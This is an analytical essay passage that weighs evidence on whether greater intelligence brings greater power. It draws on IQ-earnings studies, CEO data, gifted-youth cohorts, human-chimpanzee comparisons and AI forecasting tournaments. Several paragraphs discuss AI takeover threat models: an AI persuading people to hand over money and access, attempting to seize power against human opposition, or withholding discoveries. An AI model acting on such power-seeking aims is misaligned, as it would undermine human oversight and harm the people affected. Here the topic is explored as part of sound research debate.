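Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later added Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. They found almost the same pattern there as in Finland, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and almost none of them had the lowest scores. So the data from two of the three countries contradict the plateau.

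The plateau is also questionable as evidence about returns, because it comes from sorting men by income and then averaging their test scores, which Terviö calls the "flipped-axis approach". This method shows what we can infer about a man's intelligence from his pay. To measure returns, researchers have to sort men by intelligence and then average their pay, which can give a curve of a different shape.

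A model by Denrell and Liu, on which Keuschnigg and colleagues built, illustrates how. As a post on the blog Oikofuge describes it, simulated people with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Highly skilled people succeed often, but there are many more moderately skilled people, and enough of them get a lucky start to outnumber the highly skilled at the very top. The most successful people are therefore less skilled, on average, than somewhat less successful people, even though skill helps throughout.

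When Terviö sorted the Finnish men by test score, average earnings rose with scores across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. In research by Aghion and colleagues that Terviö cites, about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

### Chief executives

Chief executives of large companies control money and people, so they are a better test of power than high earners in general. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them had run a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. The military had measured the men's height and cognitive ability at age 18. Psychologists had also interviewed them to rate their "noncognitive ability", which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness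 to take responsibility.

The table describes the median chief executive of a large company, meaning one with more than about $1.3 billion in assets.

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than this median executive. Many had chosen medicine or engineering, but about 18,000 worked in management, over 100 times the number of large-company chief executives. Noncognitive ability had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive, and an extra centimeter of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

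Chief executives of large companies earned about twelve times as much as the general population. Adams and colleagues attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the three traits. They suggest that experience, connections and luck may explain much of the rest. This is good evidence for a weak version of the skeptics' view, in which intelligence helps people gain powerful positions but other things they need are much scarcer.

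Adams and colleagues' results don't support Chollet's stronger claim that the benefits of intelligence stop. To check whether very high intelligence might even be a handicap for an executive, they divided the highest-scoring men into groups that each made up about 1% of the population. Pay kept rising with ability in nearly a straight line.

Top jobs are also a poor measure of absolute achievement, because their number is roughly fixed. If every manager in Sweden became much more intelligent overnight, Swedish companies might accomplish far more, but they would have no more chief executives than before.

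### Differences within the top 1%

Chollet compares IQs of 130 and 170, a range that most studies barely cover because so few people score that high. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth was designed to study people in this range. Its researchers used the SAT, a university entrance exam, to find exceptionally able children of about 12, and have followed more than 5,000 of them into adulthood. Most were in the top 1% for their age, equivalent to an IQ of about 135 or higher.

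Park, Lubinski and Benbow tracked 1,586 of these children for more than 25 years and counted their patents and scientific publications. The blog Information Processing (2009) reports that the quarter with the highest mathematics scores clearly outperformed the rest. The researchers compared people with similar degrees, so the advantage did not come only from more time in education. In a later paper that Information Processing (2012) quotes, Lubinski concluded that there did not appear to be an "ability threshold" beyond which more ability stops helping.

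Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the wider research on such thresholds and reached much the same conclusion. The studies that found a threshold put it at different levels, and several of them were small. Larger studies mostly found none. Cognitive test scores still correlated only modestly with creative achievement in the general population, at about 0.2.

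Chollet was therefore wrong that there is no evidence of a benefit for patents and publications. There is less evidence of a benefit for power. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), by a former participant, quotes results for two of the study's groups four decades later. The participants had 681 patents and more than 7,500 refereed articles between them, and 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. Only 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. That is far above the rate for the population, but about 98% of this extremely able group held no such position.

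Even the academic results partly support the skeptics. *When lightning strikes twice* (2016), by Matthew Makel and colleagues, followed 259 people whose childhood scores corresponded to IQs of 160 or more. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents, but only 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university, close to the 4.1% for the less select groups. The comparison is rough because the other groups were about ten years older and had had longer to get tenure. Professorships are also limited in number, like top jobs in business.

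### What a narrow range does to a correlation

Range restriction is a precise statistical effect, and working through it shows which of these results proponents can use it against. Suppose that achievement, y, rises in a straight line with ability, x, and also depends on other influences, e:

y = bx + e

If x and y are both in units of their standard deviation in the full population, the slope b equals the correlation r. Ability then accounts for r² of the variance in achievement, and the other influences account for 1 − r². Now take only people within a narrow band of ability, where the standard deviation is u times as large as in the full population. The variance due to ability shrinks to r²u², while the variance due to other influences stays the same. The correlation within the band is therefore

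r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the correlation falls to about 0.17, so ability explains 3% of the variation in achievement instead of 25%. These numbers are realistic. In a bell curve, the standard deviation of the top 1% is about 0.31 times that of the whole population, so a researcher who studied only mathematically precocious children would see a drop of roughly this size.

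The slope b does not change, so each additional point of ability brings the same average gain in achievement inside the band as outside it. The gain is harder to detect because the other influences are now large by comparison, but a bigger sample can make up for that.

Range restriction is therefore a good answer to anyone who cites a weak correlation among very intelligent people. It does not explain the Swedish plateau, because Keuschnigg and colleagues sampled nearly the whole range of male ability and their finding concerned the shape of the curve. It also does not explain why so many men who scored higher than the median chief executive never became chief executives.

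The formula also assumes that the group was selected for its ability. Selecting people for their success does change the slope. A man of ordinary intelligence who runs a large company probably had other advantages, such as good connections, which hide part of the effect of intelligence when he is compared with other chief executives. The three traits explain only about 9% of the variation in pay among chief executives, but this probably understates how much the traits matter. Comparisons between chief executives and the whole population don't have this problem.

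When proponents say that humans span a narrow range, they usually mean narrow compared with all possible minds. No one has a sample of possible minds, so we have no value of u to put into the formula. The main difficulty is extrapolation, because a curve that fits the human data well can take almost any shape outside the human range. The table gives three invented curves for achievement, with the average person at 100.

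| Curve | 3 standard deviations above average | 20 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off: 100 + 50 tanh(x/5) | 127 | 150 |
| Straight line: 100 + 10x | 130 | 300 |
| Accelerates: 100e^(x/10) | 135 | 739 |

About one person in 700 is more than three standard deviations above average, and at that point the curves differ by only a few percent. Real careers are noisy enough that researchers would struggle to tell the curves apart. At 20 standard deviations, the highest prediction is about five times the lowest. But it isn't clear what 20 standard deviations would mean, since IQ tests rank people against one another and nobody has ever scored that high.

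This supports Yudkowsky's claim that human differences set no bound on what a more intelligent mind could do. It also means that proponents can't use human evidence to show that such a mind could do a lot. Anyone who extends the human trend has chosen one of the curves without data to support it. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this mistake in his reply to Chollet, where he says he is only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

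The steepening in Finland and Norway and the plateau in Sweden deserve a little weight because they are evidence about how the curve bends within the human range. They don't deserve more because a curve that steepens at first can level off later.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky's argument from genetics is about the design of the brain, but the range-restriction objection depends on people differing little in ability. People with nearly identical brains might still differ greatly in what they can do, just as two cars of the same model perform very differently if one has a faulty engine.

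If human ability spans a narrow range, an improving AI system should pass through it quickly, which is a testable prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary timeline in which AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. It might then match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein the next day.

Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of AlphaGo's sudden success. In 1997 the best Go program had needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. But Grace's data on how computer performance improved over longer periods changed his mind. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. At the time, self-driving cars also seemed to him to have been stuck for a while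 between the worst and best human drivers.

Alexander discusses several ways to reconcile these slow crossings with the similarity of human brains:

- Grace's own explanation is that harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection removes them only gradually. People differ because different parts of the same machine are slightly broken. If so, the differences say little about how hard it would be to build a better machine.
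- People may be using brains that evolved for other purposes. Alexander imagines a child with a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Some people may be better than others at getting their brains to do something as unnatural as chess. Alexander doubts that this explains driving, which relies on abilities that brains did evolve for.
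- A program may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its overall score stays in the human range for a long time.
- The human range may simply be very wide, with Einstein as far above an average person as an average person is above a mouse. Alexander finds this hard to believe but thinks it fits the data well.

Commenters on the essay pointed out a bias in its examples. People organize contests between humans and machines only when both have a chance of winning. Nobody holds such contests in arithmetic, where computers overtook everyone almost at once. At any given time, most tasks on which humans and machines are close will be ones where machines take a long time to cross the human range. Grace's data may therefore exaggerate how wide the range usually is.

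The time a technology takes to cross the human range depends on how fast it is improving as well as how wide the range is. If computing power doubled every two years during the fifty years that chess took, it grew about 33-million-fold. One commenter explained that so much growth brought only steady progress because early chess programs examined every possible sequence of moves. The number of sequences multiplies with each additional move, so each doubling of computing power let a program look only a little further ahead. Measured in computing power, the human range in chess was enormous for these programs, but it might be much narrower for a program with a better method.

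In mathematics, AI recently took about three years to cross a range comparable to the one that took fifty in chess. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored near the middle of the field on the AMC 12, an American high-school contest. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had left open. Proponents predicted fast crossings, so this speed counts in their favor. But AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on computing and research in those years, so AI could have crossed even a wide range quickly.

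If the human range is wide, Chollet's evidence becomes stronger, because the most intelligent people are then far more able than everyone else and most of them still have little power. Proponents would lose their main reason for setting that evidence aside, but Alexander notes that they would gain a different argument. Evolution produced human intelligence in a short time, so a very wide range may mean that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

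## Humans and chimpanzees: intelligence or accumulated culture

Proponents compare humans with other apes to look beyond the narrow range of human intelligence. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and looks much like an enlarged version of it, with a bigger prefrontal cortex. Yet humans have nuclear weapons and have walked on the Moon. If a modest difference in brains produced this difference in power, a machine that surpassed humans by a similar margin might gain a similar advantage.

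In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky uses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to counter the argument from highly intelligent people. He argues that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that no human can reach the Moon.

Skeptics accept that the gap in power is enormous but attribute it to culture, meaning the knowledge, tools and institutions that each generation inherits and adds to.

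### Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth

The Moon landing can't settle this disagreement, because it needed both brains and culture. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore turned to the fossil record, which shows brains growing long before there was much technology. His argument has five steps:

1. Brain tissue is expensive. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscles or the immune system.
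2. Natural selection tends to move energy to wherever it adds most to survival and reproduction. In a rough equilibrium, a little extra energy brings about the same benefit in the brain as anywhere else in the body.
3. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with only 19% of its energy. If more thinking would bring little benefit, or more neurons would add little thinking, the brain should shrink. In the same way, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will use efficient light bulbs to cut the electricity bill.
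4. The brains of human ancestors grew instead.
5. Improvements in how brains worked must therefore have made a larger brain more worth having. Larger brains produced more thinking, and more thinking produced enough extra offspring to pay for the energy.

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of growth. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, brain growth should have slowed, but brain size rose steadily or even accelerated. Natural selection might have hidden a slowdown by acting more strongly on brains over time. Yudkowsky accepts that it probably did so, but uses two standard formulas to show that this can't explain everything. If a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N:

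probability that it spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

generations this takes ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to almost 9,000 generations, or roughly 200,000 years. If improvements to the brain had become nearly worthless, evolution would have almost stopped producing them.

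He concludes that intelligence did not become much harder to improve on the way to humans. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, so they should find the same improvements easier to make. Recursive self-improvement would speed up progress further.

The five steps are plausible, but Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little from them about the size of the returns. They also concern reproduction rather than power. A slightly cleverer ancestor could have won food and mates from its neighbors even if the group gained no more control over its environment. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that if everyone competed for the cleverest partners, small differences in intelligence would have brought disproportionately large rewards. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and thinks there has been no strong pressure toward larger brains in very recent evolution.

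### A gain that happened once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) calls the difference between humans and chimpanzees "zero-to-one". Humans have symbolic language and build on one another's inventions, while most of what a chimpanzee discovers is lost when it dies. Once a species can preserve discoveries, its knowledge can grow for thousands of generations. A more intelligent successor couldn't repeat that step, because humans have already taken it.

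Hanson makes essentially the same point. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the research on human uniqueness shows that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, without any clear change in its architecture. He also said that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind, which makes his reason for discounting the other side's evidence easier to check than most.

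Grace applies the idea to projects within human society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's participation. We should not expect an AI system somewhat more intelligent than one person to build better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. Similarly, a person twice as intelligent as anyone else can buy a larger share of the technology that everybody uses, but does not get technology that is twice as good.

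Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about tools by noting that ancient and modern humans differ little biologically. They write that modern people, measured by power, are already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports the skeptics. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, he imagines showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person could not tell that it would cool a house, because it relies on a relation between temperature and pressure that nobody had yet discovered. Brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so what separates that person from us is accumulated knowledge.

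But Narayanan and Kapoor compare humans with other humans, which can't explain why chimpanzees never built up a comparable culture. Yudkowsky suggests that even if implants could copy skills from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra. If he is right, culture increases what a brain can do but can't make up for abilities the brain lacks.

### Toddlers and apes

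If humans have more general intelligence than apes, they should do better on every kind of mental task. If they are instead specialized for learning from one another, they should be far ahead only on social tasks, at least before culture has had much time to shape their abilities.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two quantities was larger. The social tasks included following another person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

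| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

This is close to what the cultural account predicts. However, the tie on physical tasks depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Children beat chimpanzees on the other three cause-and-effect tasks. Without the stick task, the children's physical score would be about 73% and the chimpanzees' 67%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be much closer to what proponents mean by intelligence.

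The difference in age is a bigger problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of development ahead. The physical tasks may also be a poor measure of the benefits of a larger brain, since macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, later scored about as well as the great apes on the same set of tests.

Chimpanzees also outperform older humans on some tasks. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes trained chimpanzees that often beat people at remembering the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. In matching pennies, a simple game of outguessing an opponent, chimpanzees can reach the best strategy faster than humans. These are narrow skills, but they count against the idea that humans have more of every mental ability.

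### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book, which Collins reviews, collects cases in which capable adults lacked the local culture. In 1845 John Franklin took two British ships and more than a hundred men into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all the men died. The Netsilik Inuit had long lived in the same area, hunting seals through the ice and building houses from snow.

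In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior while eating plenty of nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha ground it with water and baked it in ashes, which reduced the danger whether or not they knew why. A third explorer, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

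The explorers and the local people had the same kind of brain, so these cases separate culture from intelligence unusually well. They show how little an intelligent adult may be able to work out in a year or two, even when the alternative is death. The comparison with the Netsilik is imperfect because Franklin's party was much larger than the groups that usually lived off that land. And because intelligence didn't differ, the cases can't show how a much more intelligent newcomer would have done.

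The history of technology has the same limitation. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution about 250 years ago. For most of that time, humans had nothing like the power that proponents point to now, so their brains were clearly not enough by themselves, though more capable ones might have produced that power sooner.

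Humans may also have kept evolving during this period. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genetic change has sped up a hundredfold since farming began, but thinks much of it may have affected abilities such as digesting milk.

Henrich's account also explains the brain growth that Yudkowsky relies on. Once a group had useful knowledge to pass on, a brain that could learn more of it would have been worth the extra energy it used. Both accounts predict that brains would grow, so the growth does little to decide between them.

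### Why the comparison has no slope

Humans and chimpanzees differ in the size and organization of their brains, and also in language, hands, length of childhood and numbers. There are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Even a model that reduces all this to two differences, brains (B) and culture (C), has too many unknowns:

gap in power = aB + cC + dBC

Here a is the effect of brains alone, c is the effect of culture alone, and d measures how much each increases the value of the other. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives one equation with three unknowns, so almost any value of a will fit if c and d are adjusted to match. Henrich's explorers had the same brains as the local people, so B is zero. Their fate is some evidence that c is large, but it can't be used to estimate a or d. Yudkowsky's example of chimpanzees with implants is an argument for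 a large d, but nobody has run that experiment.

Other species do little to settle whether intelligence or accumulated culture explains human dominance. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. Elephants also have larger brains than humans. But no other animal has accumulated culture on anything like the human scale, so humans are the only example of what such accumulation does for a species.

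The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, identifies another confound. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at all three. The jump in human power may have been so large partly because these easy changes were still available. AI developers constantly select their systems for usefulness and have probably found many of the easy improvements already. This is a reason to doubt that AI will make a similarly sudden jump, but it is not a reason to doubt that AI could far surpass humans in smaller steps.

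### Does AI start with the advantage?

If the skeptics are right that accumulated culture accounts for most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, language models would start with a large part of that advantage, because they absorb much of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at drawing on this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But people have the same knowledge, so to pull ahead, AI systems would have to add to it faster or use it better.

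Yudkowsky thinks AI systems could pull ahead of humans by sharing knowledge better, because humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold that separates them from chimpanzees. People share what they know through speech and years of schooling, while an AI system could copy itself along with its skills. He also gives the skeptics' answer, that going from no sharing to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. The table, whose numbers are all invented, turns his example into a simple calculation. A group's strength is its number of members multiplied by the fraction of their thinking that others can build on, except that a group that shares nothing has a strength of 1, because each member works alone.

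| Group | Members | Share others can build on | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals without culture | 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| A small human society | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| A large human society | 100 million | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| A few AI systems | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Many AI systems | 1 million | 100% | 1,000,000 |

In this model, a thousand humans easily outdo 100 million animals, but a thousand AI systems that share everything are no match for 100 million people, which supports the skeptics. A million such systems would equal those people, however, even if each system were no more intelligent than a person. Having crossed the threshold first therefore does not protect humans from a group that is large enough and shares well enough.

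The printing press is some evidence that humans could still gain from better ways of sharing knowledge long after they first acquired culture. It made nobody more intelligent, but Yudkowsky argues that it and the Industrial Revolution that followed brought larger gains than speech or writing had. The evidence is weak because the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after the press and had many other causes. It is also awkward for proponents, since the gains would have come from better communication rather than greater intelligence.

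Some knowledge is hard to share by copying text. Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of what organizations know is not written down, and that learning it may require separate experience in each industry or even each company. The well over a thousand books on Franklin's ships did not teach the crews to live like the Netsilik. Acquiring new knowledge can take even longer. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle of practice and feedback like the one game programs complete in hours, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to restrict experiments on people and institutions for the same reason.

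The comparison with chimpanzees also fails because humans could use what AI systems discover, while chimpanzees have never been able to use human knowledge in this way. Grace expects that moderately superhuman systems or their owners would mostly sell the systems' work, so their discoveries would add to the knowledge people share. How much this sharing protects people depends on whether AI systems or their owners keep the best discoveries to themselves.

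In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) also attributes power to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI system outthinking the world.

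## Forecasting and persuasion: a limit predicted in advance

Most people who argue about Go, intelligence tests or chimpanzees already know the results they are explaining. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor took a bigger risk by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

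Skeptics chose this test themselves, and forecasting and persuasion are both open-world tasks, so skeptics could not attribute an unfavorable result to fixed rules and easy practice. An AI system that could foresee its opponents' decisions, or persuade people to give it money and access, would also have a large advantage in gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be much easier to control if it never gets far ahead of people at these two tasks.

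*AI as Normal Technology* argues that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many other areas, it argues, trained people are already close to the irreducible error, the part that chance makes unavoidable for any predictor. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on LessWrong, objects that AI moved far ahead of people in predicting the shapes of proteins, where slowness was not what held people back. That is a fair objection to the general claim about speed, but it tells us less about elections, because a given protein usually folds the same way every time, so chance matters less.

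### How much a perfect forecaster could gain

The Brier score is a common measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and someone forecasts p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

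Skill can reduce only the (p − q)² term, not q(1 − q). For an event with a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can lower it further. Someone who says 0.6 is off by ten percentage points but expects 0.22, only 0.01 worse, and someone who says 0.5 expects 0.25.

However, a "true probability" of 0.7 is only the best anyone can do with a given set of information. Suppose a hundred events all look 70% likely to a good forecaster, but a better one can see that half of them are 90% likely and half are 50% likely. The better forecaster expects an average score of 0.17. The good forecaster couldn't tell from their own record that a better forecast was possible, because about 70 of the hundred events would happen, as forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore still be some way from the limit.

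A small improvement in the score can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and a bettor knows that the true probability is 0.7. The bettor's Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.01. If the bettor stakes a quarter of their money, a win increases the total by about 17% and a loss reduces it by 25%. Typical growth is about 2% per bet, so after a hundred independent bets the bettor would typically have almost nine times as much money.

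Something like this may already be happening. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that a startup founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks AI systems can make such profits without being more accurate than the best people, because they can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week. The founder did not expect to do it again, since the system had already taken most of the easy money, which came from other people's mistakes.

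Better forecasts help much less with a plan that has to work on the first try. If a plan needs ten independent steps, each with a 0.7 chance of success, it will succeed about 3% of the time. A planner who knows these odds can decide not to try it, but knowing them doesn't make the steps more likely to work. So the value of a small advantage in forecasting depends on how many separate decisions can use it and whether the forecaster survives being wrong. An AI system that trades or runs a company makes many such decisions, but one that tried to seize power against human opposition might get very few attempts, which supports the skeptics' case.

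### Why put the ceiling at the human level?

In its July 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The best forecaster in a village will usually lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. In 1980, skeptics would have named professional pundits as the limit, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and the website Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The Project adds that evolution never selected people for a low Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts.

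The argument about broken ceilings is based on how often people have set new records, not on how large the gains were. The men's 100-meter record fell many times between 1912 and 2009, but only from 10.6 seconds to 9.58. The reply also uses running as an example, to make the point that nobody should mistake the fastest sprinter's speed for the speed of light. Cars did go far faster than any sprinter, because nothing about the road prevented it. Skeptics claim that forecasting is different because the events themselves are partly random, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be.

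Some of the historical gains also came from averaging forecasts, which cancels out individual forecasters' errors but helps less and less once most of those errors are gone.

The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that human ability is exactly at the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only that human ability be close to the limit, and the AI Futures Project partly agrees with them about forecasting, saying there is probably some room for improvement but "it may not be very much".

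### AI against superforecasters on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that draws questions from a large, constantly updated bank, so models have to predict things that haven't happened yet. The paper compared forecasts on the same questions from members of the public, superforecasters and dozens of language models. In the first results, the best models did only about as well as the public.

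Claims of parity with superforecasters began the next year. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, the evidence was the system's Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two rounds of questions whose answers were already known. The system's web searches could therefore have turned up the answers, though the researchers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results.

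In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, made a similar claim about questions that were still unresolved when the models answered. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who still ranked first overall. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems the figure was about 15%. The test did not detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

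About half the benchmark's questions are generated from data series such as stock prices, where a computer's ability to look up past figures helps a lot. The rest come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. On these "market questions", Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score that spring at 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. By July, Cassi's system had moved ahead of the superforecasters' median forecast.

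Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but several of its objections are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the benchmark has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions that newer models answered. They mostly worked alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The market questions also included one that had little to do with geopolitics, which asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

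Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Models on ForecastBench have access to the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark's leaderboard. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than repeating the price, and none reliably did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

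A skeptic could take the market price as a good estimate of the irreducible limit, since neither people nor machines could beat it. But a forecaster who sees a good price has little reason to depart from it, so the benchmark gives little indication of how well an independent forecaster could do. Some evidence also suggests that prices can be beaten. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In September 2025, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut to which the market gave a probability in the low 90s. They were right, although their advantage in Brier score on that question was less than 0.01.

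### A live human team

Metaculus runs a tournament that addresses several of these objections. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describe 99 questions that people and AI systems ("bots") answered in early 2026. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

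For a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better. For each average score, the last column of the table gives the bots' forecast that would produce it if an event had a true probability of 0.70 and the Pros always forecast 0.70.

| Season | Bots' average score | Pros significantly ahead? | Equivalent bot forecast |
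|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 0.46 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 0.49 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 0.41 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 0.39 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 0.62 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.67 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the bots were far behind and not visibly improving. About a year later they had nearly caught up. In the summer season, individual Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The bots' gains changed some experts' minds. De Neufville withdrew a year-old claim that language models could not compete with the best forecasters (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, now thinks that human judgment partly makes up for analysis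 people don't have time to do. For one question, for example, the company's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopian government files.

The near-tie is little evidence for or against a ceiling at the human level, because both sides would expect bots to catch up with people. Skeptics would expect them to stop there and proponents would expect them to keep improving, so later results matter more. Alexander reached the same conclusion in July 2026. He called the prediction "a great test case" and wrote that if AI forecasting levelled off at the standard of the best humans, Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research. If it went far beyond people, he would expect the same in other skills. He thought there should be a decisive answer within two years.

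The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. The scoring rule would produce some slowdown even if the bots kept improving steadily. The penalty for an error grows roughly with its square, so moving from 0.39 to 0.62 in the example gains about 19 points, while correcting the remaining error gains about one. To score well above zero, the bots would need knowledge that the Pros don't have.

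If the bots took a small lead, the tournament results might not show it. In spring the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. With results this variable, Metaculus would need more than 1,600 shared questions to have a good chance of detecting a lead of 1.25 points.

Both people and machines are clearly short of the limit when forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, a summer 2026 forecast gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. A single example proves little, since 5% events do happen. But errors that repeatedly go in the same direction are not random, and a better forecaster could correct for them. Two forecasters can therefore be equally accurate because they share a mistake.

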